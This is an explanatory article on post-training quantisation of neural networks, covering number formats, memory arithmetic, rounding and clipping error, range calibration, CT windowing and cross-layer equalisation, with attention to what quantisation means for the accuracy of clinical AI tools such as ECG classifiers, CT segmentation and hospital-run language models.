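# Post-training quantisation of neural networks: accuracy effects and the risks for clinical deployment

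## What quantisation is and why clinical software uses it

In machine learning, quantisation means storing and processing the numbers inside a neural network with fewer bits each. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and quantisation replaces these with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Post-training quantisation (PTQ) does this after training, without retraining the network. The quantised network needs less memory and, on suitable hardware, runs faster and draws less power. Its answers are close to those of the original but not always the same. Researchers and hospitals have used quantisation to fit medical models onto wearable heart monitors, single graphics cards and hospital servers.

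### What a network stores and computes

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every patient. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each scan, heartbeat or sentence. The last activations are scores, such as 0.83 for "collapsed lung", which the software turns into an answer.

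One output of one layer looks like this:

A = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the w's are weights, the x's are incoming activations and b is another number set during training. The sum can have thousands of terms, and a network computes many such sums for each input. Engineers call each multiply-and-add step a multiply-accumulate operation. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, attribute most of the energy used to run a network to these operations and to moving data between memory and processor. Using fewer bits per number reduces the energy needed for both. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for storing the numbers by a factor of 4 and, by their estimate, the computation needed to multiply matrices by a factor of 16.

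The product of two 8-bit numbers can be as large as 127 × 127 = 16,129, which does not fit in 8 bits, so the hardware adds up the products in a 32-bit register and converts the total back to 8 bits for the next layer. This conversion rounds the total, so every layer introduces small errors that carry through to later layers.

### The number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. The 32-bit version, FP32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (how large or small the number is) and 23 for the fraction (its digits). The two common 16-bit versions are BF16, which keeps the full range of FP32 with fewer digits, and FP16, which has more digits than BF16 but a smaller range. INT8 and INT4 are 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers.

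| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Distinct bit patterns | Largest value | Bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 4.3 billion | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 65,536 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,536 | 65,504 | 2 |
| INT8 | whole number | 256 | 127 (lowest −128) | 1 |
| INT4 | whole number | 16 | 7 (lowest −8) | 0.5 |

Representing a weight such as 0.05 with a whole number requires a scale, the step size between neighbouring integer levels. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, the step is about 0.008 with 256 levels and about 0.13 with 16 levels. With only 16 levels, a weight of 0.05 rounds to zero.

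The choice of format also depends on the hardware. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models of 8 to 24 billion weights at Lausanne University Hospital. The hospital's three older graphics cards had 72 GB of memory in total and could not handle BF16, so the software expanded BF16 weights to FP32. A model of 24 billion weights then needs 96 GB instead of 48, so some layers had to go into the server's ordinary memory. The team used no quantised models. It left out larger models even in quantised form, to avoid confounding the comparison.

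### The memory arithmetic

The memory for a model's weights is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. For a language model with 7 billion weights, counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes:

- FP32: 7 billion × 4 bytes = 28 GB
- FP16 or BF16: 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- INT8: 7 billion × 1 byte = 7 GB
- INT4: 7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 GB

Actual memory use is somewhat higher, because the scales take up a little space and the activations take up rather more. This extra memory often determines which models a hospital can run. A consumer graphics card with 16 GB has 2 GB left after loading a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, and nothing left after loading an 8-billion-weight one. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs for Clinical Admission-Note*, a study of software for editing admission notes, used models of these sizes because they fit on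 such a card after 4-bit quantisation.

By the same calculation, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tested models for explaining cancer treatment plans to patients, ran its largest models in 4-bit form to fit them on one 80 GB card. These were quantised versions, except for OpenAI's open models, which the company originally released in a 4-bit format.

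### How PTQ differs from other ways of shrinking a model

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) also produces a low-precision network, but it simulates the low precision during training or fine-tuning so that the weights adapt to the error. Nagel and colleagues find that in most cases PTQ is enough to keep 8-bit accuracy close to that of the floating-point original, and they recommend QAT for lower precision. QAT needs the training code, computing time and labelled training data. A hospital that downloads a finished model has none of the original training scans, and a manufacturer may no longer have the right to use them. PTQ needs at most a small set of unlabelled samples, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, prefer it for medical imaging for this reason.

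Pruning deletes weights, usually the smallest ones. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Quantisation keeps the network's structure and all its weights, but stores the weights at lower precision.

Developers often combine these techniques, in which case a reported loss of accuracy reflects their combined effect. In *KAN-Former*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) built a detector of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) for wearable devices. They pruned it, retrained it briefly to recover accuracy, and then applied PTQ to reach INT8, losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The original model had 1.16 million weights and took up 4.64 MB at FP32. INT8 alone would reduce that to 1.16 MB, but the final file is 298 KB, so pruning presumably removed about three quarters of the weights. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the accuracy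 loss came from rounding.

### Why clinical software uses it

The review *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (Nguyen and Hy, 2026) names three obstacles to running large models in clinics: privacy rules that make it hard to send scans to a cloud service, procedures that need fast results, and hospitals that lack powerful hardware or a reliable connection. Quantisation helps with all three. A systematic review, *Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), counts 72 studies of it in imaging.

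Battery-powered devices have the tightest limits. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Architecture Search-Based ECG Classification for Low-Power Edge Deployment in IoT Healthcare*, built a heartbeat classifier for a wearable monitor. It runs on a small microcontroller, sorts each beat into one of five classes and sends only the abnormal ones to the patient's phone. PTQ to INT8 reduced its working memory from 46.8 to 21.7 kB and its accuracy from 97.9% to 97.4%. It still had 20,861 weights and performed 265,272 multiply-accumulate operations. Each classification used 5.51 millijoules, compared with 16.14 millijoules for the largest INT8 version they tried, so choosing a compact network also mattered.

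Demand for compact, on-device models is growing quickly, as handheld ultrasound shows. The manufacturer Clarius announced in October 2026 that its app contained 30 AI models, up from 16 in December 2025, including tools for measuring the bladder and the heart's pumping function (Imaging Technology News, *Clarius App Includes 30 Specialized Ultrasound AI Models*, 2026). This growth is not evidence that the app uses quantisation.

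For 3D scans, the concern is speed. A CT or MRI scan is a block of many millions of small cubes (voxels), and segmentation software has to assign each one to an organ or to the background. Qu and colleagues converted seven segmentation networks from FP32 to INT8 and timed them on one graphics card. Their U-Net, a standard design for this task, shrank from 23.11 to 6.61 MB, and its processing time fell from 2.62 to 1.05 milliseconds. Its average overlap with the expert outlines stayed at 0.822. Across the seven networks, size fell by a factor of 2.4 to 3.9 and time by a factor of 2.1 to 2.7. These gains are useful but far below the theoretical 16. They also tested simulated quantisation, which rounds the values but still computes in floating point, and found that it saved neither space nor time. A study that only simulates INT8 can therefore estimate the effect on accuracy, but it provides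 little information about speed on a real device.

Hospitals that run language models on their own servers do so mainly to keep patient data in-house. University Hospital Bonn runs DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, on a single machine with eight 80 GB graphics cards. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is now a regular service for a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. The eight cards hold 640 GB, but the model would need 671 GB even at one byte per weight, so it must be quantised to fewer than 8 bits per weight on average.

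In a one-week pilot, 22 radiologists used the Bonn system for ten kinds of writing task. They reported no critical errors in six of the tasks, including translating and simplifying reports. They reported critical errors most often in drafting conclusions from findings. The pilot had no unquantised model for comparison, so we cannot tell whether quantisation contributed to those errors.

Besides privacy, local models have the advantage of staying frozen at a known version, whereas an outside vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction from radiology* (2026) notes this advantage, and its models run in 4-bit form on a 24 GB consumer card.

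### How to measure what quantisation does

Most clinical classifiers produce a score, and the software reports a finding when the score exceeds a set value, the operating threshold. The usual measures are:

- Sensitivity: of the patients who have the disease, the share whom the software flags.
- Specificity: of the patients who do not have it, the share whom the software correctly leaves unflagged.
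- Prevalence: the share of all tested patients who have the disease.
- Area under the ROC curve (AUROC): the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It covers all possible thresholds at once.
- Dice overlap: for outlines on a scan, twice the number of voxels that both outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If an expert marks 1,000 voxels of a tumour, the software marks 900 and they share 800, the Dice overlap is 1,600 / 1,900, or about 0.84.

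When a disease is rare, a quantised model can miss many more patients than the original with little change in accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. For example, among 10,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity detects 90 cases and raises 495 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94.95%. If the quantised version detects only 80 cases and raises the same number of false alarms, it misses ten more patients, but accuracy falls only to 94.85%.

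The heartbeat classifier shows a mild case of this. About 83% of its test beats were normal, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Li and colleagues also report the macro-F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and gives all five classes equal weight, however rare. It fell by 2.3 percentage points, from 0.899 to 0.876.

AUROC has a different limitation because it depends only on the order of patients' scores. If quantisation lowered every score by 0.03, that order would not change and neither would the AUROC. But with an operating threshold of 0.50, a patient who used to score 0.52 would now score 0.49, and the software would report nothing. A developer who keeps the old threshold has to check the sensitivity and specificity of the quantised model at that threshold.

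Results so far differ widely. The U-Net kept its average score at 8 bits. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency department triage, the language model Qwen3-8B got 68.90% of cases right at 16 bits and 43.06% at 4 bits. The smaller model runs on the device or hospital server, but the larger one is usually the one that passed clinical validation. This raises the question of what a developer must show before the smaller model may be used in place of the larger one.

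## How real numbers become 8-bit integers, and how the range is chosen

A quantised model differs from its reference model because the software replaces the real number for every weight, and often for every activation, with the nearest available integer. A developer first has to choose the smallest and largest real numbers that the integers should cover, and most of the difficulty lies in that choice.

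### The formula and its inverse

With k bits there are 2ᵏ integers, from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. For a range from xₘᵢₙ to xₘₐₓ, the scale s and the zero point z are:

s = (xₘₐₓ − xₘᵢₙ) / (2ᵏ − 1)

z = −round(xₘᵢₙ / s)

The integer that stands for a real number x is then:

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵏ − 1)

Here "round" means rounding to the nearest integer, and "clamp" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 2ᵏ − 1 with 2ᵏ − 1. The reverse map gives back an approximation of x:

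x̂ = s(q − z)

Qu and colleagues used these formulas for their 3D segmentation networks. Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, define the scale as levels per unit instead of units per level, so scale values from different papers are not always comparable.

Take a layer whose activations run from −0.5 to 1.5, and the activation x = 0.30:

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
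|---|---|---|
| Scale s | 2 / 255 = 0.0078 | 2 / 15 = 0.133 |
| Zero point z | 64 | 4 |
| x / s | 38.25, rounds to 38 | 2.25, rounds to 2 |
| Stored integer q | 102 | 6 |
| Returned value x̂ | 0.298 | 0.267 |
| Error | 0.002 | 0.033 |

Rounding the zero point to an integer shifts the range slightly, to between −0.502 and 1.498 at 8 bits, but it ensures that the real number zero converts back to exactly zero. This matters because many layers pad the edges of an image with zeros, and ReLU, a very common function, replaces every negative activation with zero. If zero came back as 0.003, all of these values would be too high by 0.003.

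### Rounding error and clipping error

Inside the range, the nearest level is never more than half a step away, so the rounding error lies between −s/2 and s/2. Software that computes guaranteed error limits for a network has to allow for an error of this size. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, over any interval that crosses a rounding boundary, no straight-line approximation of the rounding function has a worst-case error smaller than s/2.

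The typical error is smaller than the worst one. Suppose that the values fall evenly between the levels. The error e is then equally likely to take any value from −s/2 to s/2, with density 1/s and a mean of zero. Its variance is the mean of its square, which *StatQAT* (2026) derives as follows:

(1/s) ∫ e² de, from −s/2 to s/2, = (1/s) × (s³/12) = s²/12

The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.29 s. In the example, that is 0.0023 at 8 bits and 0.038 at 4 bits. The result holds only if the distribution of values changes little across one step. Jonkus (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Weight Discretization in Deep Learning*, points out that this approximation is better at 8 bits than at 4 or 2.

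Each extra bit roughly halves the step size. Going from 8 to 9 bits raises the number of steps from 255 to 511, so s falls from 0.0078 to 0.0039. This halves the largest possible rounding error and cuts the error variance to a quarter. Going from 8 bits down to 4 makes the step size 17 times larger and the error variance 289 times larger.

Unlike rounding error, clipping error has no upper limit. In the 8-bit example, an activation of 2.0 would need the integer 319. The clamp reduces this to 255, which converts back to 1.498, an error of 0.50. That is 128 times the largest rounding error. An activation of 3.0 would have an error of 1.50.

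*Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) splits the expected squared error into a rounding term for values inside the range and a clipping term for values beyond each end. Widening the range reduces the clipping terms but increases the step s, which increases the rounding term. The table shows this trade-off for normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using the clipping formula from *StatQAT* and s²/12 for the rounding term.

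| Range | Clipping error | Rounding error, 4 bits | Total, 4 bits | Rounding error, 8 bits | Total, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.01154 | 0.00593 | 0.01746 | 0.00002 | 0.01156 |
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.00240 | 0.00926 | 0.01166 | 0.00003 | 0.00243 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.00041 | 0.01333 | 0.01374 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.00001 | 0.02370 | 0.02371 | 0.00008 | 0.00009 |

The best of these ranges ends at 2.5 standard deviations for 4-bit integers and at 4 standard deviations for 8-bit integers. The range can be wider at 8 bits because 256 levels are enough to cover the rare large values as well, whereas with only 16 levels it is better to cut more of them off.

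A developer who knows the distribution of the values can calculate the best range instead of trying several. *Post-training 4-bit quantization of convolution networks for rapid-deployment* (2018) writes the total error as a function of the clipping limit and finds where the derivative is zero. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution, the best limits at 2, 3 and 4 bits are 2.83, 3.89 and 5.03 times the distribution's width parameter.

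### How integer arithmetic reproduces a layer

Many early quantisation methods compressed only the stored weights, and the device still calculated in floating point. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, showed how a phone could run a network with integer arithmetic alone. Google, where the team worked, adopted the scheme in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on small devices.

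A layer computes A = b + Σ w x. If the weights have a zero point of 0, replacing each number with its quantised version gives:

A ≈ b + s_w s_x Σ q_w (q_x − z_x)

All the weights in the sum share the scale s_w and all the activations share s_x, so both scales can move outside the sum, leaving only integers inside it.

Suppose a small layer has the weights 0.40 and −0.25 and a bias b of 0.30. The incoming activations are 0.30 and 0.90, so the exact output is 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.225 = 0.195. The activations use the 8-bit range from before, −0.5 to 1.5. The weights use signed integers from −127 to 127 for the range −1 to 1, so s_w is 1/127. The integer version goes like this:

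1. The weights become 51 and −32. The activations become 102 and 179.
2. The bias becomes a 32-bit integer. Its step is s_w × s_x, or 0.0000618, so 0.30 becomes 4,858.
3. The device computes 4,858 + 51 × (102 − 64) − 32 × (179 − 64) = 3,116. In real units that is 0.192.
4. The next layer expects 8-bit inputs. If its range is also −0.5 to 1.5, the device multiplies 3,116 by s_w × s_x / s_out = 0.00787, which gives 24.5 and rounds up to 25. Adding the zero point gives 89, which stands for 0.196.

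In this example the last rounding happens to cancel most of the earlier error. In other sums the errors add up.

Because the multiplier in the last step is not an integer, Jacob and colleagues write it as a number between 0.5 and 1 times a power of two, here 0.504 × 2⁻⁶. The device stores 0.504 as a large integer, multiplies by it and then shifts the bits of the result, so it needs no floating-point arithmetic.

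The 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 66,000 products, even if each is the largest possible here, 255 × 127 = 32,385. The bias gets 32 bits because a layer adds the same bias to many outputs, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction, whereas random rounding errors partly cancel.

Some operations do not fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues left softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities, in floating point. Nagel and colleagues warn that smooth functions such as the sigmoid need either dedicated hardware support or an extra quantisation step before them, and that step can reduce accuracy considerably.

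### Symmetric and asymmetric ranges

The activations in the example use asymmetric quantisation, in which the range can start and end anywhere. The weights use symmetric quantisation, in which the range is centred on zero and the zero point is 0.

Asymmetric ranges are a better fit for data that isn't centred on zero. For activations between −0.5 and 1.5, a symmetric range would have to run from −1.5 to 1.5, which increases the step from 0.0078 to 0.0118 and leaves the levels below −0.5 unused. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a signed symmetric range leaves half its levels unused. Unsigned integers, which start at zero, avoid this problem.

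The disadvantage of a zero point is extra arithmetic, and the amount depends on whether the activations or the weights have one. If the activations have one, the correction depends only on the weights, so a developer can subtract it from the bias in advance. In the worked example, the correction is 64 × (51 − 32) = 1,216. If the weights have one, the correction depends on the incoming activations, so the device must compute it again for every input. Wu and colleagues note that this can cancel the speed advantage of integer arithmetic. Symmetric weights are therefore commonly combined with asymmetric activations, and *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) pairs them the same way.

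Some software makes the choice for the developer. TensorRT, which runs networks on NVIDIA's graphics cards, uses symmetric quantisation for both weights and activations, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*. Wu and colleagues found symmetric activations sufficient at INT8 for all the networks they tested.

### How many numbers share a scale

Jacob and colleagues used one scale for all the weights in a layer's weight tensor, which is called per-tensor quantisation. Each output channel of a layer has its own set of weights, and this method works badly when some channels have much larger weights than others. The team found that the weight ranges of different channels in a layer sometimes differed by a factor of more than 100.

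Per-channel quantisation gives each output channel its own scale. Suppose one channel has weights between −1 and 1 and another has weights between −0.01 and 0.01. A shared 8-bit scale would have a step of 0.0079, so every weight in the second channel would round to −0.0079, 0 or 0.0079. With its own scale, the second channel would have 255 levels instead of three.

EfficientNet b0, a compact image classifier, shows how much granularity can matter. Wu and colleagues quantised only its weights, to INT8, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. The FP32 model scored 76.85%, the per-channel version 76.72% and the per-tensor version 76.68%. Developers usually merge a network's normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before quantising, to save time. This does not change what the FP32 network computes, but it multiplies each channel's weights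 by a different factor. When the layers were merged first, the per-tensor version scored 12.93%, while the per-channel version still scored 76.72%.

Per-channel scales for weights add little computation, because each output channel has its own sum and needs only one multiplication at the end. They are harder to use for activations, because each sum combines activations from many input channels, and different scales could not be factored out of it. Most systems therefore use one scale per tensor for activations.

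Per-block quantisation divides the weights more finely still. *VS-Quant* (2021) gives each short vector of weights within a channel its own scale, so one large weight reduces precision only for the others in its vector. Storing the scales takes extra space. If 32 weights of 4 bits each share one 16-bit scale, each weight effectively needs 4.5 bits. The hardware must also combine partial sums that have different scales, which many integer accelerators could not do when Nagel and colleagues wrote in 2021.

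### What gets quantised, and when

Weight-only quantisation stores the weights as small integers but leaves the activations in floating point. The software converts the weights back to floating point before each multiplication. This saves memory and reduces the data the processor has to fetch, but the arithmetic takes no less computation. TensorRT supports INT4 only in this form. *Advances in the Neural Network Quantization* (2024), a review, distinguishes weight-only methods for language models, which mainly shrink the model, from methods that quantise both weights and activations, which also speed up the multiplications.

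A label such as "INT4" or "8-bit" does not show whether a developer quantised only the weights or the activations as well. The difference matters to clinical users because the weights are the same for every patient, so quantising only the weights adds no clipping error that depends on the patient.

Activations change with every input, so their range needs a separate decision. In static quantisation, the developer fixes the range in advance from sample inputs. In dynamic quantisation, the software measures the range for each input while the model is running. Static ranges are faster, but they clip unusually large activations, which can affect patients unlike those in the sample. Dynamic ranges that run from the smallest to the largest value avoid this clipping, but a single extreme value in a scan makes the rounding coarser for the rest of that scan. Jonkus describes static ranges as the default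 and dynamic ones as the choice when inputs drift too far from the sample.

Simulated quantisation rounds the values but still computes in floating point. It can be a step towards real integer execution. Qu and colleagues first inserted conversions into the network that turn each value into an integer and straight back. These conversions marked the operations that TensorRT then replaced with real INT8 ones.

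Simulation is a convenient way to compare settings, but its results can differ from those of the device. Nagel and colleagues give the example of a layer that adds the outputs of two branches. If the branches have different scales, the same integer can represent a different real number in each, so the device has to convert at least one output before adding. A simulation that omits this conversion also omits the rounding error it introduces.

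### Choosing the range from sample inputs

A developer can read the range of the weights from the finished model. To set static ranges for activations, the developer uses range calibration, which involves running a calibration set through the reference model, recording each layer's activations and choosing limits for them. A few batches of samples are often enough.

Suppose the activations in the calibration set lie between −0.5 and 1.5 as before, except for a single outlier that reaches 15.

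If the developer keeps the outlier, the step grows from 0.0078 to 15.5 / 255 = 0.061, almost eight times as coarse. Only 33 of the 256 levels lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The activations 0.30 and 0.33 were four levels apart and now share one, so the later layers receive the same value for both. If the developer cuts the outlier off, the ordinary values keep the 0.0078 step, but 15 becomes 1.498.

The frequency of outliers determines whether clipping or keeping them gives the smaller total squared error. Clipping adds about 13.5² = 182 per outlier, while keeping the outlier adds only about 0.0003 per ordinary value. Keeping it therefore gives the smaller total unless outliers are rarer than about one value in 600,000. At 4 bits, keeping the outlier leaves just two levels for everything between −0.5 and 1.5, and the threshold is roughly one in 2,000. A limit between 1.5 and 15 can give a smaller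 error than either option.

Developers mostly use four methods to set the limits:

- Minimum and maximum: the range covers every value in the calibration set. Nothing in that set gets clipped, but one outlier can make the step very coarse.
- Percentile: the range covers a fixed share of the values, such as 99.99%. Out of a million activations, the 100 largest in magnitude then fall outside it.
- Least squared error: the software tries many ranges, quantises the recorded values with each one and keeps the range with the smallest mean squared difference from the originals.
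- Entropy: the software compares the distribution of the values before and after quantisation and keeps the range that changes it least.

The entropy method needs a little more explanation. It measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)), measures how much quantisation changes the distribution of activations. P(i) is the share of the original activations in bin i of a histogram, and Q(i) is the share after quantisation. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero. If four neighbouring bins hold 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% of the activations, and a coarse step merges them in pairs, only the pair totals of 60% and 40% are kept. Spreading each total evenly over its pair gives 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and a divergence of 0.086. A finer step would keep the bins separate but leave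 more values outside the range. The software in *Hardware-Aware Neural Network Compilation with Learned Optimization* (2025) builds a histogram with 2,048 bins, simulates quantisation at 100 candidate limits and selects the limit with the lowest divergence.

The squared error of a clipped value grows with its distance from the limit, so one distant value can outweigh many thousands of small errors. KL divergence depends on how many values fall in each bin, not on how far they are from the limit, so a rare outlier has almost no effect on it. The entropy method therefore tends to work well if the outliers are unimportant and badly if the network relies on them.

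Wu and colleagues compared several of these methods at INT8. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the three image classifiers and the F1 score on a question-answering test for the language model BERT Large, all as percentages.

| Network | FP32 | Maximum | Entropy | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.16 | 75.82 | 76.05 | 75.68 | 75.98 | 75.97 |
| Inception v4 | 79.71 | 0.12 | 79.60 | 78.16 | 79.63 | 79.12 |
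| EfficientNet b0 | 76.85 | 22.3 | 72.06 | 70.87 | 68.33 | 51.88 |
| BERT Large | 91.01 | 85.92 | 37.40 | 26.18 | 89.59 | 90.20 |

The calibration method hardly affects ResNet50's accuracy. Inception v4 keeps almost all its accuracy with entropy calibration, but with maximum calibration it does no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. BERT, by contrast, keeps most of its performance with maximum calibration and loses more than half of it with entropy, presumably because its few very large activations carry information that later layers depend on. No method was best for every network, so the team recommends trying several and measuring the accuracy of each.

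The effect of the range method also depends on the number of bits. Nagel and colleagues quantised only the activations of ResNet18, a smaller image classifier with an FP32 accuracy of 69.68%. At 8 bits, minimum-maximum and least squared error gave almost the same accuracy, 69.60% and 69.59%, but at 4 bits they gave 18.82% and 31.40%. Accuracy at 4 bits rose to 59.07% when the range of the final layer was instead chosen to preserve the probabilities that its scores imply. Least squared error counts all the scores equally, although a classifier with 1,000 classes produces many small scores that do not affect its answer and only a few large ones that do.

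A weight range that gives a smaller numerical error can still give a less accurate network. Jonkus calculated weight ranges for ResNet18 that minimised the mean absolute error and compared them with plain minimum-maximum ranges. The calculated ranges reduced the error in most of the settings tested, but at INT8 the model using them scored 67.56% on ImageNet, compared with 69.71% for the minimum-maximum model and 69.86% for the original. This is probably because clipping shifts a layer's average output, and later layers pass the shift on. Among 500 small networks with 4-bit weights, those with larger shifts tended to lose more accuracy (correlation 0.76 for the calculated ranges). Only a test of the finished model on the clinical task can show whether a range was a good choice.

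### A CT example

A scan goes through a similar conversion before it reaches the network. CT scanners measure in Hounsfield units (HU) how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, with water at 0 and air at −1000. A 12-bit scan has 4,096 possible values, for example −1024 to 3071. Storing this whole range in 8 bits gives a step of 4,095 / 255, or about 16 HU.

Radiologists rarely look at the whole range of CT values at once. They choose a window, and the software shows everything below it as black and everything above it as white. *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*, a study of measuring muscle on CT, explains how the width of the window determines the number of Hounsfield units (HU) per grey level. A window from 0 to 80 HU in 8 bits has a step of about 0.3 HU. Raw CT values are whole numbers, so this step loses nothing inside the window. Values outside the window are clipped to its limits,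 so all dense bone becomes 80 HU and air becomes 0 HU.

Early stroke is a demanding case because brain tissue short of blood looks only slightly darker than healthy tissue. Alzahrani, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in 142 patients in *Assessing Brain Tissue Viability on Nonenhanced Computed Tomography After Ischemic Stroke*. Tissue that treatment might still save averaged 34.7 HU, compared with 37.3 HU at the same place on the healthy side of the brain. Tissue probably beyond saving averaged 29.6 HU, compared with 37.5 HU. *Feasibility of CT attenuation values in distinguishing acute ischemic stroke* found an average difference of 8.7 HU.

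| | Full range, −1024 to 3071 | Window, 0 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Step at 8 bits | 16 HU | 0.3 HU |
| Savable tissue, 2.6 HU darker | 0.16 steps | 8 steps |
| Tissue beyond saving, 7.9 HU darker | 0.5 steps | 25 steps |

With the full range, the quantiser formula rounds every value between about 24 and 40 HU to 32. All four averages from Alzahrani and colleagues round to that same level. Real scans are noisy, so some points in the darker tissue would still be rounded to the next level down. A network that averages over a region could therefore recover part of the difference, but it would have much less information to use.

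Radiologists face a related problem when choosing the range of CT values, or window, to display on a screen. *Detection of Early Ischemic Changes in Noncontrast CT Head* (Mainali, Wahba and Elijovich, 2014) examined the scans of 50 patients with suspected stroke. Radiologists using a standard window 100 HU wide reported early signs of stroke in 18% of the patients. A neurology resident who narrowed the window to 30 HU found them in 70%. The resident was a different reader and knew that stroke was suspected, so the narrower window may not explain the whole difference.

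*Practical Window Setting Optimization for Medical Image Deep Learning* (2018) lists three common ways that medical imaging software handles its input: converting a single window to a grey image, combining three windows as the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, and using the wide range without a window. Many pipelines then save the result as an 8-bit image, even if the network uses FP32.

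*Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* describes a system for enhancing chest CT. The system uses 8-bit images with windows 400, 700 and 1,500 HU wide, so each integer step covers 1.6, 2.7 and 5.9 HU respectively. Those steps may suit the chest, but the steps in the two wider windows would blur or erase the faint contrast of an early stroke.

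Other developers keep more bits. *DLLabelsCT*, a tool for outlining the pancreas, applies a 400 HU window and saves the result as a 16-bit image. This practically eliminates the rounding error, but values outside the window are still lost. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* also favours 16-bit storage, but notes that some deep learning software supports only 8-bit images.

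Some evidence from chest X-rays suggests that the extra bits help. *WindowNet* (2023) trained one classifier on 12-bit images and another on 8-bit versions of the same images. The average AUROC was 0.772 with 12 bits and 0.759 with 8, and 12 of the 14 classes scored higher with 12 bits. Each network was tested on the format it was trained on. A network trained on 12-bit images and given 8-bit ones only after deployment could not have adapted to them during training.

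Quantising the network can add another rounding step at the input. In the integer-only scheme of Jacob and colleagues, every layer takes 8-bit inputs, including the first. Converting the input to 8 bits adds no error if the developer has already windowed the scan to 8 bits and the first layer uses the same 256 levels, but it introduces the 16 HU step if the reference model received the full CT range in floating point.

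On graphics cards, the input often stays in floating point. Qu and colleagues, for example, kept FP32 for the input and output of their INT8 segmentation networks. But an engine that accepts FP32 input can still round the values just before its first INT8 layer, so the developer has to check where quantisation first happens. Keeping the whole first layer in floating point avoids this problem. Many researchers working with very few bits have done so because the first and last layers are especially sensitive.

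## Methods that reduce quantisation error without retraining

Rounding each number to the nearest level at 8 bits keeps many networks close to their reference models but ruins others, and at 4 bits it often fails. Most methods for reducing the error without retraining work by rescaling the numbers before rounding or by choosing more carefully which way to round each one.

### Uneven channels and shifted averages

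Per-channel scales give channels with small weights enough quantisation levels, but some hardware doesn't support such scales. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) proposed cross-layer equalisation as an alternative, which makes the channels' weight ranges more similar before quantisation and needs no data.

The method relies on a property of ReLU: multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A developer can therefore divide the weights and bias that produce a channel by some number s, and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by s. The network's output stays the same. If the channel's largest weight is r₁ in the first layer and r₂ in the next, the best choice is:

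s = √(r₁ / r₂)

The channel's largest weight is then √(r₁r₂) in both layers. For example:

| Channel | Largest weight, layer 1 | Largest weight, layer 2 | s | Largest weight afterwards, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In layer 1, the shared 8-bit step falls from 1/127 to 0.2/127, and the number of levels in channel B rises from three to about 127.

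Nagel and colleagues tested equalisation on MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier for phones. The model scored 71.72% on ImageNet at FP32 but only 0.12% at INT8 with one scale per tensor. Equalisation raised the INT8 score to 69.91%. Dividing by an s below 1 enlarges a channel's bias and widens the range of its activations, so the team also moved part of the large biases into the next layer. This raised the score to 70.92%, slightly above the 70.65% they got with per-channel scales.

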